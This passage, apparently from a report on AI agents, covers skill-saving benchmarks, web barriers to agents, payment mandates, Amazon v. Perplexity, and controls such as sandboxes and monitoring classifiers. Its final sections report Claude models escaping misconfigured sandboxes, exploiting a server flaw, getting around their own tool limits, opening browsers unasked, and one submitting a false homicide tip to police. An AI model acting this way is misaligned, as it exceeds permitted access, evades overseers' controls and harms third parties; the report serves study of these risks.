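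The average benefit of human-curated skills hardly changed, from 16.2 points across seven agents in the first version to 16.6 across 18 in the latest. The three agents in the table gained more, partly because each ran in its own company's harness. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

Li and colleagues read the records of twelve runs to find out why the self-written skills did so badly. In one task, the agent had to work out an object's mass from a 3D scan. In the skill it wrote, the agent warned that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent in the next session ran the script without questioning it and got an answer that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-curated skill contained the opposite warning. In another task, an agent spent so long writing the skill that it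 never produced an answer.

The largest success came from a leak, in which one author listed the exact page elements the test would check and so gave the next session something close to an answer key.

In ten of the twelve runs that the researchers read, though, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, which can explain why it didn't improve but not why it got worse. The researchers chose runs with extreme results, so these may not be typical. They also changed the test for the 3D scan ten days later to accept answers based on millimetres. A few missing runs could account for another one to three points of the loss. There is therefore good evidence that these skills didn't help, but it is less clear that the skills themselves did harm.

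*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found that self-written skills made almost no difference to agents' scores on finance tasks, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. The average score was 36.6% without skills, 37.1% with self-written skills and 52.8% with human-curated ones. The half-point gain from self-written skills could easily be due to chance, and the agents typically used twice as many tokens to get it.

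The 16-point gain from the human-curated skills came partly from finance programs included in those skills, which agents in the other two groups didn't have. To choose a portfolio of 30 shares, for example, an agent needs a table of 900 numbers that describes how the prices move together. A model that copies out the table may change some of the digits, which can change the best portfolio. The program uses the original table. In tasks that mostly involved reading company accounts, the skills added only 5 points.

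Human-curated skills seem to help most when they contain a specific fact or method that the agent wouldn't have thought of. For the flood task in SkillsBench, the skill named the statistical distribution that US government hydrologists use, and the average pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Length alone helped little, as the five tasks with the longest instructions improved by less than a point on average.

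### Finding the right skill among 34,000

In SkillsBench, the right skills are already in the agent's folder. A real agent may have to find them in a large collection, or manage with skills that don't quite fit. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 34,198 public skills and made the conditions harder one step at a time. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks.

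| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, to load if it wished | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with others | 43.5% |
| The whole collection to search, including the curated skills | 40.1% |
| The collection without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

A 20-point benefit shrank to 3 points. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower than they did without any skills, perhaps because they followed advice that didn't apply.

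Opus 4.6 often failed to open skills that would have helped. When it had only the curated skills, it opened all of them in 49% of runs. When the researchers mixed in other skills, this fell to 31%. Agents missed more skills when they had to search for them. The best search method let the agent try several queries and compare the results, and its top five results included about 66% of the right skills. A single search by meaning found 47%, and agents that could search only by keyword found 27%.

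Liu and colleagues also argue that SkillsBench overstates how much skills help. The three skills for its flood task give the source of the water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the flooded days. Together, these come close to a full solution. Li and colleagues banned skills that contained answers to particular tasks and screened for them, but a skill can follow that rule and still fit one task much better than anything an agent would find in a public collection.

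Agents can recover some of the lost benefit by rewriting the skills they find. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which comes with no skills, Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% of tasks without skills and 65.5% when it could search the collection and adapt the skills it found to the task. Rewriting helped much less when the collection contained nothing relevant.

### Skill∞ tests its drafts

In October 2026, Tao, Wu and colleagues, in *Skill∞*, reported the first result in this group that favours skills written by agents. They ran 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna in Codex:

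| Skills | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, untested | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system that tests its skills | 54.5% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Skill∞ starts with a nearly empty skill for each task. An agent tries the task with it, and a second agent, the optimizer, reads the record of the attempt. The optimizer writes one or two new versions of the skill and must state, for each, what it changed, what it expects to improve, and what result would prove it wrong. It then runs the new versions and gives them to an independent reviewer, which rejects any that the agent never opened. The optimizer picks the best version and repeats the process, with a limit of four new versions per skill.

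One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. The first attempt exported all 60 individual parts correctly but put the combined parts in the wrong place. The optimizer traced the error to how the agent had grouped the parts and calculated their positions, and added a script that did both correctly. The agent then passed all five test runs, after failing all five with the original skill.

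The optimizer's own instructions are also a skill, and Skill∞ uses the same process to improve them. At first, the optimizer too readily accepted new versions of a skill that scored no better than the old ones. It then rewrote its instructions to accept a tie only if the run showed progress on the problem the new version was meant to fix. The improved instructions added 4.8 points to the pass rate, which was 55.9% without them.

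Skill∞ leads human-curated skills by 4.3 points, but most of that lead comes from five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% and the human-curated skills scored 40%. Without those tasks, its lead on the other 78 would be about 1.3 points. The human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, where an agent is perhaps less likely to discover an expert's method by trial and error. But Skill∞ also beat them by 5.3 points when the researchers changed the model, and by 3.6 points when they changed the harness.

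The optimizer had help that an agent usually wouldn't. Its instructions were to read the test code and, where useful, the reference solutions to its training tasks. In the 3D example, it found the correct grouping rule in the program that had generated the right answers. An agent using a restaurant's website would have no such program to read. The experts who wrote the human-curated skills had help too, because they knew which tasks the skills were for.

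### Skills from a stronger model's successful runs

In November 2026, Chalef and colleagues at Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents, tested the company's own product. It learns from records of earlier runs, but only if something other than the agent, such as a test suite or an authorized person, has confirmed that the run succeeded.

One language model reads the confirmed runs and writes a skill, linking each claim to the event that supports it. Another model checks the claims and removes those that the events don't support. The software doesn't try out the new skill before agents start using it. Instead, it adjusts the skill's position in search results according to what happens next. Part of the ranking is this weight:

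w = (k × n / (n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate tasks whose successful runs support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k controls how much evidence it takes to change the weight. If k is 4 and a skill comes from one successful run, its weight starts at 0.5, then either rises to 0.75 after four successful uses or falls to 0.25 after four failures.

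In the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried each task first. Three cheaper models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) then tried the same tasks with and without the skills from Opus 5.5's successful runs. The tasks covered customer service at a bank, everyday apps and office administration. Skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, settings and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. For example, Haiku 5.5 at medium effort went from 21.1% to 36.6% on the banking tasks, where Opus 5.5 scored 57.2%.

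The gains depended on whether Opus 5.5 had solved the task. It attempted each banking task four times:

| Opus 5.5's result | Number of tasks | Average gain for the cheaper models |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all four attempts | 40 | 17.0 points |
| Passed one to three | 27 | 5.0 points |
| Passed none | 30 | 0.6 points |

The first group supplied about four fifths of the total gain, though some of that may have come from a shortcut. The bank hides certain tools, and an agent has to search a large set of documents for their names, which include numbers it couldn't guess. The skills contain those names, which are useful to an agent that works at the bank every day but are more like stored facts than a better method.

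Skills also caused some failures. In the everyday apps, one task involved songs the user had liked *and* downloaded, and another involved songs the user had liked *or* downloaded. The software merged the two procedures and kept only one rule.

### Does testing explain the difference?

*Skill∞* provides the best evidence that saving skills helps an agent, because it compared methods using the same model, harness and tasks. The two methods that wrote skills without testing them scored within three points of having no skills, while the methods that tested and revised them gained 9 to 15 points. Testing could matter this much because a task may need several correct tools. Suppose 70% of the tools an agent writes are correct. If it saves them all, a task that needs three tools will have three correct ones only 34% of the time (0.7³). If a test catches 90% of the faulty tools and passes all the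 good ones, about 96% of the saved tools will be correct, and all three will be correct 88% of the time.

But the methods that tested their skills could also learn from the training material, and Skill∞ used about three times as many tokens to write a skill as Anthropic's skill-creator did. Tao and colleagues didn't include a method that had the same information and token budget but skipped testing, and such a method might have done better than 48%.

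The test also has to measure what the user wants. SkillWeaver saved functions from runs that succeeded at tasks it had made up for itself, and those functions helped few models. The script for the 3D scan ran without an error but gave the wrong mass. Success was easier to check in Voyager, because the game shows whether the agent now has a stone pickaxe. For a restaurant booking, the page might show "Confirmed" when the restaurant's own list hasn't changed. An agent that relies on the page could record every run as a success and save a faulty tool.

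Chalef and colleagues avoid some of these problems by requiring outside confirmation, but they confirm the run rather than the skill. This is probably why the mistake about liked and downloaded songs got through, since it came from combining two runs that were each correct.

### Does saving help with new tasks?

Much of the evidence comes from strong models providing tools or skills for weaker ones. In LATM, GPT-4 wrote tools for GPT-3.5. GPT-5's tools helped smaller models more than they helped GPT-5 itself, and Opus 5.5 supplied the skills for three cheaper models. Saved tools and skills can be valuable even if the strong model doesn't improve. A company could pay for Opus 5.5 to solve a task once and use a cheaper model from then on. Similarly, developers already use strong models to help write tool servers for other agents.

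Help from a stronger model isn't the whole explanation, however. In Skill∞, GPT-6 Luna both wrote and used the skills. In a smaller test by Chalef and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, drew its skills from its own successful attempts at a text game about household chores. With those skills, its success rate in rooms it hadn't seen rose from 42.8% to 75.4%, and its rate on tasks that involved heating something rose from 4% to 65%. A model can evidently learn from its own successes if it gets a reliable signal of which attempts succeeded.

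The household test is also the clearest evidence that saved skills can help with tasks other than the ones they came from. But the new games belonged to the same six types as the old ones, and success at one type, moving two objects, didn't improve. The gain was also smaller, at 8.2 points, when the prompt already included a worked example of the right type.

On less similar tasks, the gains were small. In office administration, the cheaper models improved by 2.0 to 5.6 points on tasks that Opus 5.5 had failed, where any help must have come from skills for other tasks or from some other change to the prompt. An earlier experiment excluded 152 tasks from the training material. Four of its comparisons showed gains of 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the rest were too close to zero to tell whether there was an effect. These gains are similar to the 3 points that Opus 4.6 gained when it had only a public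 collection to use.

Skill∞ prepared a separate skill for each benchmark task, so it doesn't settle the question. The optimizer's own instructions worked on many kinds of task, but the 3D export task seems to have been one of the tasks used to improve them. Preparing each skill also took 8.7 million input tokens, most of them repeated text that providers charge less for. That could be worthwhile for a task a company does every day, but not for one that comes up once.

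Chen wanted agents to write code for situations that nobody had foreseen. A saved tool can't help the first time an agent meets such a situation, since there is nothing to retrieve, but it may help from the second time on. A skill for one restaurant's booking page will probably work for other restaurants that use the same booking software, and it may help somewhat on a different site with a similar form. It won't help much with a restaurant that takes changes only by phone.

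## What stops a correct program from completing the action?

An agent can write a correct program and still fail to book a table, because other people and companies have to accept what the program does. In the office experiments with self-written code, the researchers ran the services themselves and gave the agents access. Most companies on the open web haven't arranged access for agents, and some are trying to keep them out.

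### One booking from start to finish

Suppose the restaurant can't seat the user and Ana at one o'clock on Thursday, so the user asks the agent to book another restaurant, which requires a $40 deposit. However good its code is, the agent depends on someone else at six points.

1. **Reaching the site.** The restaurant, or a security company that it pays, decides whether to answer the agent's requests.
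2. **Logging in.** The agent needs the user's password, a browser in which the user has already logged in, or an access token from the booking service. Chen's agent that couldn't open a tweet failed here.
3. **Proving identity.** The service may text a code to the user's phone or ask for a fingerprint or a passport. These checks are meant to establish that a particular person is there, so the agent can't honestly pass them without the user.
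4. **Agreeing to terms.** The agent ticks a box to accept that the restaurant keeps the deposit if nobody turns up. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, software can form a contract for the person who uses it even if nobody reviewed what it did. The terms therefore probably bind the user, and they may also forbid bookings by agents.
5. **Paying.** The user's bank can decline the payment or ask the user to confirm it in an app.
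6. **Dealing with a person.** Someone at the restaurant reads the booking and may cancel it because of a private party, or phone the user with a question. The agent can write a polite reply, but it can't free up a table.

An agent that clicks the wrong button may succeed if it tries again, but retrying won't help if the restaurant doesn't accept agents.

### How sites recognize and refuse automated visitors

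Every request to a website comes from an IP address, which identifies a connection to the internet. The request usually contains a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser or program. Sites can compare both with lists of known bots and limit how many requests they answer from one address. They can also look for behaviour that would be odd in a person, such as completing a long form in a second. Some show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

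Blocking automated programs involves guesswork. Many unrelated programs may run on machines rented from the same cloud company, so their IP addresses reveal little about who operates them. A site that blocks those addresses to stop one abusive program may also block an agent trying to buy something.

There is little good data on how often sites block agents, partly because researchers tend to remove such sites before testing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 38 of its tasks from an existing set of 200 on live websites. It excluded tasks on sites that block automated access, but also duplicates and tasks that only involved navigation, so the rate of blocking can't be calculated from these numbers. Benchmark scores, including ClawBench's, therefore mostly describe how well agents do on sites that don't block them.

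### How an agent can identify itself

An agent can help a site recognize it by signing its requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a standard way to do this. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. It works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
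2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. It adds three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of the request. They contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The site allows, limits or blocks the agent according to its own rules.

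A site can respond to an unsigned request with a 403 error and require a signature. An agent that interprets the response correctly can sign the request and resend it.

The signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. The signature needs to cover only the site's name and the key's address, so someone who intercepted a signed request could reuse the signature at the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Booking forms usually send details such as the date and number of guests in the body of the request, which the signature doesn't cover unless the agent adds a further check.

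The proposal is still a draft, but some sites can already use the method. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare checks these signatures for its customers, and the group in charge of the standard had aimed to submit the draft for approval by the end of April 2026.

Signatures would help most where a site's operator welcomes some agents and wants to tell them from impostors. Where the operator wants no agents at all, a signature won't get an agent admitted and makes it easier to block, so a company that expects a refusal has a reason not to identify its agent.

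### Permission to use an account

The simplest way to let an agent log in is to give it the password. The agent can then do everything the user can, and the service may have no way to tell the two apart. Users also have to trust whoever stores the password. Meta says its personal agent, Muse, uses people's passwords and payment methods from secure storage but "has no visibility into" them. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

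With OAuth, which MCP servers also use, the user doesn't share the password with the agent. The agent gets a token limited to the scopes the user approved. The user can later cancel the token without changing the password.

But the service has to offer OAuth, and its developers write the list of scopes, which can have the same gaps as a catalogue of tools. A booking service might have one scope for reading bookings and another for changing them, but none for changing only Thursday's booking or spending no more than $40. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests allows permissions this specific, if the service supports it.

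OAuth also doesn't settle how an agent should handle identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has set up a working group on how users can securely delegate actions to agents. A user might then prove their identity once and let the agent act within agreed limits, but banks and booking services would still have to accept that proof.

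### Payments and signed mandates

When a person pays by card online, the shop normally assumes that the cardholder chose the goods and placed the order. If an agent places the order, the shop can't tell whether the user approved that exact purchase or even knows about it.

Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with this. It uses mandates, digitally signed records of what the user approved. *Agent Payments Protocol*, an online guide, describes two types. A Checkout Mandate records what the user wants to buy and on what conditions, such as a table for two on Thursday at one o'clock with a deposit of at most $40. A Payment Mandate records the amount, the timing and the card or account to use. In the first version of AP2, the shop also signed the contents of the basket and the price, so it couldn't later deny what it had offered.

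The user can sign at checkout, after seeing the final price. Since April 2026, AP2 has also supported "human not present" payments, in which the user signs the conditions in advance and the agent pays once they are met. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

| Method | Who signs or issues it | What it establishes | Status in 2026 |
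|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | The service, after the user agrees | The agent may take certain kinds of action | In wide use |
| Signed request | The company that runs the agent | The request came from a holder of a published key | Draft standard, with some early use |
| AP2 mandate | The user | The user approved a purchase or set conditions for it | Published, and under review as an industry standard |

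A mandate protects the user only if it matches what the user wants, which agents often misjudge. An agent could easily get a valid mandate for a table the user doesn't want. In *PersonaCUABench*, nine models tried 74 tasks, first with precise instructions and then with requests that simulated users had phrased in their own words. On average, the agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the precise instructions and 44.1% with the users' requests. The agents could ask questions, but only 24% of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

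#### Who bears the loss?

AP2 produces a record of approval but leaves moving the money to a bank, card network or other payment system, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. The record is useful evidence in a dispute. If the agent pays a $400 deposit under a mandate for $40, the user has good grounds for a refund. If it pays $40 for a table that meets the signed conditions but is next to the kitchen, the record supports the restaurant.

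Consumer law and the card networks' rules still determine who pays. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use is unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a user who gives an agent card details to shop with has probably given it some authority. Under the debit card rules, a payment isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Both rules predate AI agents, and it isn't clear how they apply to software that misreads an instruction.

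#### Which protocols are in use?

In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework that lets users authorize and control what agents do for them. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa is developing both into standards, and that Mastercard had completed agent-led transactions in Australia and New Zealand by April. *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT by June.

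These early deployments don't show that an ordinary restaurant would accept a payment from an agent. Stein's census found more than 1,500 MCP servers that could make payments, but shops don't have to accept them. Shops also face a choice of systems, since Visa, OpenAI and Coinbase each have their own protocol.

Some companies haven't waited for shops to adopt any of these protocols. Meta's Muse and Perplexity's Comet browser shopped through Amazon's ordinary pages, and Amazon objected to both.

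### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI assistant. When the user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go. According to the appeals court, the user's browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

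Before Comet, Perplexity had run agents through Amazon accounts that it managed. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that this could make it hard for customers to return products, and that Perplexity had agreed to stop deploying agents in the store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon then noticed Comet's assistant in the store in August 2025, and it sued in November. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

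#### The two sides' arguments

Amazon argues that a shop may decide which agents it admits, and that agents must identify themselves. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, and that it called a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" no less unlawful. Amazon also argued that Comet made shopping worse for customers by interfering with Amazon's efforts to tailor the store to them. In its later dispute with Meta, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

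Perplexity argues that its users are the ones who visit Amazon, with accounts they are entitled to use. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant does much more than display a page, and that Perplexity had described it as working like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity also said Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

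Both sides have a commercial interest in the result. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle skips the advertisements that a person would scroll past, so Amazon would have a reason to object even if the agent identified itself and never made a mistake.

#### What the courts have decided

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken this law and its Californian equivalent. She ordered the company to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold about a week later.

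On 4 August, three appeals judges cancelled the order. They held that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that Comet's assistant is a tool. They reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon, because the user's browser contacted it, while Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an AI browser. They added that blocking Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

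Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, and the case returned to the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity on its own servers. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the main basis for the August ruling would be gone.

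#### Is the user's permission enough?

Under the August ruling, a user's permission is probably enough to keep an agent from breaking the federal hacking law in the states covered by the Ninth Circuit, if the agent works through the user's own browser. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the result might be different if an agent contacts a site from its developer's servers.

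The user's permission also doesn't override a contract. The judges noted that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public information from LinkedIn didn't count as unauthorized access. But the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

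A contract claim could also reach the customer, who agreed to the terms when opening the account. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts and then reversed course, and suggests that the user who deploys an agent may be the more appropriate target. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries that people could accidentally run into serious legal trouble if they had to check every site's terms before visiting it (comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly said it doesn't want agents.

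Amazon can block agents without winning in court. On 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking the agent. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. The August ruling means Perplexity probably didn't break the hacking law, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve Perplexity's users.

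Amazon hasn't rejected agents altogether. It is a vice-chair of the FIDO working group on delegating actions to them, and its letter to Perplexity left room for an agreement. The two companies may settle on terms, such as having agents identify themselves openly or sharing revenue, as delivery apps and restaurants have.

### Which of these limits could better models remove?

Better models could remove the failures that come from misunderstanding, without anyone else having to change anything. A good agent would recognize that a 403 error may mean it has to log in, and would ask the user to do so. It could ask about the budget before agreeing to a deposit, and read the terms carefully enough to notice that they forbid agents. It could also tell the user about a refusal promptly instead of trying for another hundred steps.

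Other limits depend on institutions. Even a perfect model can't give itself an account, a passport or a place on a list of approved agents. The restaurant has to accept agents, the booking service has to offer suitable permissions, and the bank has to recognize the user's approval. Legislators or courts have to decide who pays when the agent makes a mistake. If these parties agree on standards, even today's agents will be able to complete many more bookings.

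Chen's proposal covers only part of this problem. If nobody has written a tool for a restaurant's booking service, the agent's own code may do the same job, but the agent still needs the restaurant's consent. Greater ability may even cause trouble, because an agent that is good at getting around obstacles may try to get around a refusal too.

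## How are open-ended actions kept within limits, and what goes wrong?

A company that gives an agent 60 typed tools can review all 60 definitions, and the code behind them, before the agent starts work. If none of the tools can delete files, the agent can't delete any, even if it misunderstands a request. No one can review a shell or a browser this way, because they would have to judge every command the agent might write, in every state the computer might be in.

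The command `rm -r photos` deletes a folder called `photos` and everything in it. An agent preparing pictures for a website might copy them into a temporary folder with that name, shrink them, upload the results and then run this command to tidy up, and the user would lose nothing. If the agent runs the same command in the user's home folder, it may delete the only copies of ten years of family pictures. In the formal model, these are the same action taken in different states. Small changes to the arguments matter too. `rm -r photos/temp` deletes one subfolder, but adding a stray space, as in `rm -r photos /temp`, deletes the whole `photos` folder.

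Reviewing a catalogue of tools limits the kinds of action an agent can take but not the contents of those actions, so a reviewed tool can still do harm. For example, `send_email` can send a stranger the user's password. Programs that can call only the catalogue's tools keep this limit, while giving an agent a shell removes it in exchange for a wider range of actions.

An agent with shell access can do more than even an experienced programmer expects. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes showing Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and asking it to look for the cause in the project's dependencies. He left the room, and when he came back the agent was opening browser windows on his computer, first in Firefox and then in Safari, to study the fault. He hadn't asked it to use a browser and had been fairly sure that it couldn't control one like this.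 Willison was fascinated, but someone with a bank account open in another tab might have been worried.

### What each limit covers

Permission scopes, such as those attached to an OAuth token, can be only as narrow as the service allows, and developers often grant more than a task needs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists over-broad tokens as the typical weakness behind attacks through APIs and cloud services. Scopes also don't limit what an agent can do on pages that require no login, such as a public contact form.

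A sandbox protects what lies outside it, for example by giving the agent copies of the user's files instead of the originals, but it has to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company checked recent internal tests and, in those run inside its sandbox software, found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, but no outside system was compromised as a result.

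Even a perfect sandbox must have an opening for the agent to email Ana or book a table, and the sandbox doesn't limit the effects of what the agent sends through that opening.

Network restrictions limit an agent to a list of approved addresses. This protects every site that isn't on the list, but an agent that can reach a booking site to make a reservation can usually cancel one there too. Like a catalogue of tools, the list also won't cover a restaurant site that launched yesterday.

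Human approval can cover cases that nobody listed, since a person looks at the actual action, but reviewing every action is slow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls per completed errand in ClawBench. At ten seconds each, approving them would take a user almost 11 minutes, and many people could do an errand such as booking a table themselves in that time. Users will probably also read the fiftieth request less carefully than the first. Code actions reduce the number of requests but make each one harder to judge, because a single approved script can contain a loop that sends a hundred emails.

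Software can do some of the checking. Anthropic has built a classifier that screens for models aggressively probing their testing environment, trying to leave it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such alerts are hard to use when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 100 of every million actions are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 106 will be real. These rates are invented, but any classifier that screens mostly harmless actions has the same problem.

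A dry run carries out an action up to the point where it would take effect and reports what would have happened. Many command-line programs offer one, and a database can make a change provisionally and then discard it. Few websites offer a dry run, so ClawBench had to provide its own. The state can also change between the dry run and the real action, for instance if another customer books the same restaurant table.

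When actions are reversible, the agent can correct its mistakes. A deleted file can stay in a recycling folder for a month, and programmers keep old versions of their code. But undoing an action restores the record without undoing what people did in the meantime. If the agent cancels the wrong reservation and notices an hour later, the restaurant may have given the table away, and if it sends an email by mistake, the recipient may already have read it.

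### Limiting effects instead of calls

Restricting an agent's commands requires the developer to anticipate every route to the same result. Forbidding `rm` does not prevent deletion, because the agent can still delete the folder with a line of Python or through the file manager. With open-ended actions, it is more practical to limit what the agent may change. For example, the user might allow it to alter Thursday's reservation, write to Ana and spend up to $40, and let it choose how.

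The simplest effect to limit is spending. If S is the total that the agent has spent and L is the limit, the payment system accepts a new payment p only when

S + p ≤ L

A payment system can limit an agent's spending without analyzing the agent's program or its reason for paying. It must keep a running total, however, because a limit of $40 per payment would still let an agent spend $1,000 by placing 25 deposits. Similarly, an operating system can make everything outside one folder read-only, and a database can reject any change that affects more than ten records.

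All of these rules apply where the effect occurs. Predicting effects from the agent's code is much harder, partly because the result depends on computers that the agent can't inspect. It is also mathematically impossible for a checker to determine correctly, for every script, whether running it would delete a file. A script might perform a calculation without touching any files and then delete one. It deletes the file only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that was always right could also determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. A checker can still be right about most ordinary scripts, or reject whatever it can't analyse.

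Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, look for a middle way by checking the meaning of each tool call before it runs. They point out that an agent can have permission for an action, and supply valid arguments, when the conditions that would justify the action don't hold. Their system first assigns the call to a general kind of action, so that one rule can cover every tool that makes payments. Its rules record which facts each kind of action requires and how the action changes or reveals facts about the world. For a proposed action x, the missing requirements are

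M = Req(x) \ State

Here Req(x) is the set of facts the action requires, State is the set of facts the system has verified so far, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. The system forbids any action that goes beyond what the user authorized. An authorized action can run if M is empty and otherwise has to wait.

Suppose a rule requires a confirmed time before a deposit. If the agent tries to pay before checking that the table is free at one o'clock, the system holds the payment so that the agent can check and try again. A system that could only accept or reject would have to risk the payment or abandon the booking. A language model proposes the rules beforehand, and they have to pass several checks. The developers then freeze them so that the agent can't loosen them during a task.

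This works best when it is easy to tell what a call does. The effect of `pay_deposit` is obvious, but the effect of a 50-line script or a click at position (412, 655) on the screen is less obvious. A payment system can count dollars, but some harms, such as false statements entered in a web form, have no convenient measure.

### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. The cases fall into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified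 each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a Philadelphia police form for tips. On 18 July the model wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

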